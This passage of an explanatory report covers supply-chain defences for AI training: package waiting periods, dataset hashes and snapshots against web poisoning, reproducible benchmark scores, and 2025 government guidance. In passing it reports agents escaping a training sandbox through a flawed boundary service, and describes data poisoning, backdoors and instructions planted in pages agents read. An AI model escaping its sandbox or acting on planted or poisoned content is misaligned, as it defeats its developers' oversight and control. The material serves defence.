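A *waiting period*, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. Attackers usually lose access to a popular package quickly, so the delay gives other people time to find the malware. Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. pnpm's evidence rule flagged only 17 and takes much more effort. The sample contains only attacks that somebody discovered, so waiting probably stops a smaller share of all attacks.

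Support for a waiting period before installing new releases spread quickly after a series of attacks in 2025. The main Python and JavaScript installers had the feature by April 2026, and GitHub's update service, Dependabot, made a three-day wait its default in July (Willison, 2026). Recent versions of pnpm wait one day by default, but they still accept a release less than a day old if no older one fits, unless the user sets the period explicitly.

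Waiting periods delay security fixes. According to InfoQ (2026), the pip release that added relative waiting periods also fixed two security flaws, one of which could help attackers disguise malicious code. Anyone who applied a waiting period to pip itself would have kept those flaws for longer.

Dependabot reduces this drawback by letting security updates skip the wait. But it recognises a security update only after someone has published a warning about the flaw, and maintainers often release the fix first. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured the resulting delay in Java projects. Projects with evidence of security updates adopted fixes a median of 73.2 days after release, compared with 10.4 days for those set up to receive every new version. Three extra days are few compared with either figure, but they could matter a great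 deal if criminals are already using the flaw.

Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to adapt by delaying their malware until the waiting period has passed. Waiting also depends on other people installing new releases first. A FutureSearch engineer found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a computer, and PyPI received 13 reports from users. If everyone waited a week, discovery would depend almost entirely on researchers and automated scanners that inspect new uploads.

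In training environments, a library inside a closed sandbox is hard for outsiders to attack, so waiting a week or more to update it adds little risk. But the package mirror and other services at the sandbox's boundary need fixes immediately, because a flaw in one such service let OpenAI's agents out.

### Scraped data and live pages

The curator of a web dataset can publish a hash of each file beside its address, and anyone who downloads the dataset later can discard files that no longer match. This blocks the attack that Carlini and colleagues described, in which someone buys expired domains listed in a dataset and replaces the files there. The check also discards files with harmless changes, such as an image that its owner has resized, so the dataset shrinks as the web changes.

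Dated snapshots avoid that loss by storing the content. But a snapshot also preserves any false edit made just before it was taken. US and allied agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. In guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), they suggest that collectors copy pages in random order or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

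The agencies also recommend keeping a signed log of where each item came from and who changed it, and preventing anyone from altering old entries. A developer who learns that a site was malicious can then use the log to find everything that came from that site.

Hashes can't verify live pages because there is no approved version to compare them with. News sites add stories, shops change prices, and two visitors may receive different pages at the same moment, so a changed hash is normal and doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. Developers can save every page an agent reads, with its hash and the time. This preserves the evidence even if the attacker later deletes the page, but it doesn't keep planted instructions out.

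For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder for someone who controls one site, but it would do little against a group of sites like the Pravda network. The agencies also advise organisations not to use crawled data if they can't check it properly. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because so much of their training text comes from the web.

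### Evaluations that others can repeat

A test score also needs a record of which version of the benchmark produced it, because the benchmark's name doesn't identify exactly what the model was tested on. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym left out a check that the benchmark's paper describes, so even two accurately reported ExploitGym scores might not be comparable. Benchmark maintainers can prevent this confusion by giving each version of the task set a number and a hash, and changing both whenever anyone corrects a question or a grader, so that old scores stay attached to the old version.

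Whoever publishes a score should also publish the configuration, including the exact model, prompts, tools, time and step limits, network rules, grader and number of attempts. These details can change a score substantially, as the choice of search tool did on BrowseComp-Plus and repairs to the grader and set-up did on CORE-Bench.

The strongest check is for a second party to rerun the test, but if both parties download the same tampered image, they will get the same wrong score and their agreement will be misleading. SLSA makes a similar point about software, where independent rebuilders are useful because they don't share the original build system. The second evaluator should therefore build the environment from source where possible, and check the grader against some answers worked out by hand.

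Small differences between the two scores are normal, because agents don't behave identically each time. Both parties therefore need several runs to tell whether a gap is meaningful, especially on a test with few tasks. Private questions make a rerun harder to arrange, but the owner can publish a hash of the task set in advance so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

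### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI wrote the 2025 guidance with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its ten main recommendations include tracking where data came from, checking hashes during storage and transport, and signing both the original data and every revision. The agencies also advise developers to verify the certificate of a training database at the start of each run, and to abort the run and audit the database if the check fails.

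Some passages use stronger language. For example, organisations that use third-party data "must" take measures to keep it from being compromised, but the document sets no deadline or penalty and requires no inspections. The agencies say only that buyers should strongly consider requiring certificates from data suppliers.

Some of the agencies' advice has not held up well. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results, published later that year, cast doubt on this. They also treat an abrupt change in performance as a likely sign of an attack, but the backdoors in Guo and colleagues' study barely affected ordinary scores. The advice on hashes and signatures has held up much better.

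For technical detail, the guidance refers readers to the US standards agency NIST, including its catalogue of security controls, its AI Risk Management Framework and two 2024 standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Federal agencies must follow some NIST standards in their own systems, but the framework is voluntary, and private AI developers generally don't have to follow any of these documents. NIST's more recent work on agents comes from CAISI, whose published practices for preventing cheating in evaluations are also advisory.

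A contract can turn such advice into a requirement. The SLSA specification suggests that buyers specify a required SLSA level in their agreements with suppliers, and *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference talk in favour of the standard, reports that large companies increasingly ask software vendors for provenance. An AI company buying environments could do the same. It would have to add its own terms on what matters most for training, because the 2025 guidance covers datasets for training and fine-tuning but has no recommendations for checking a grader.
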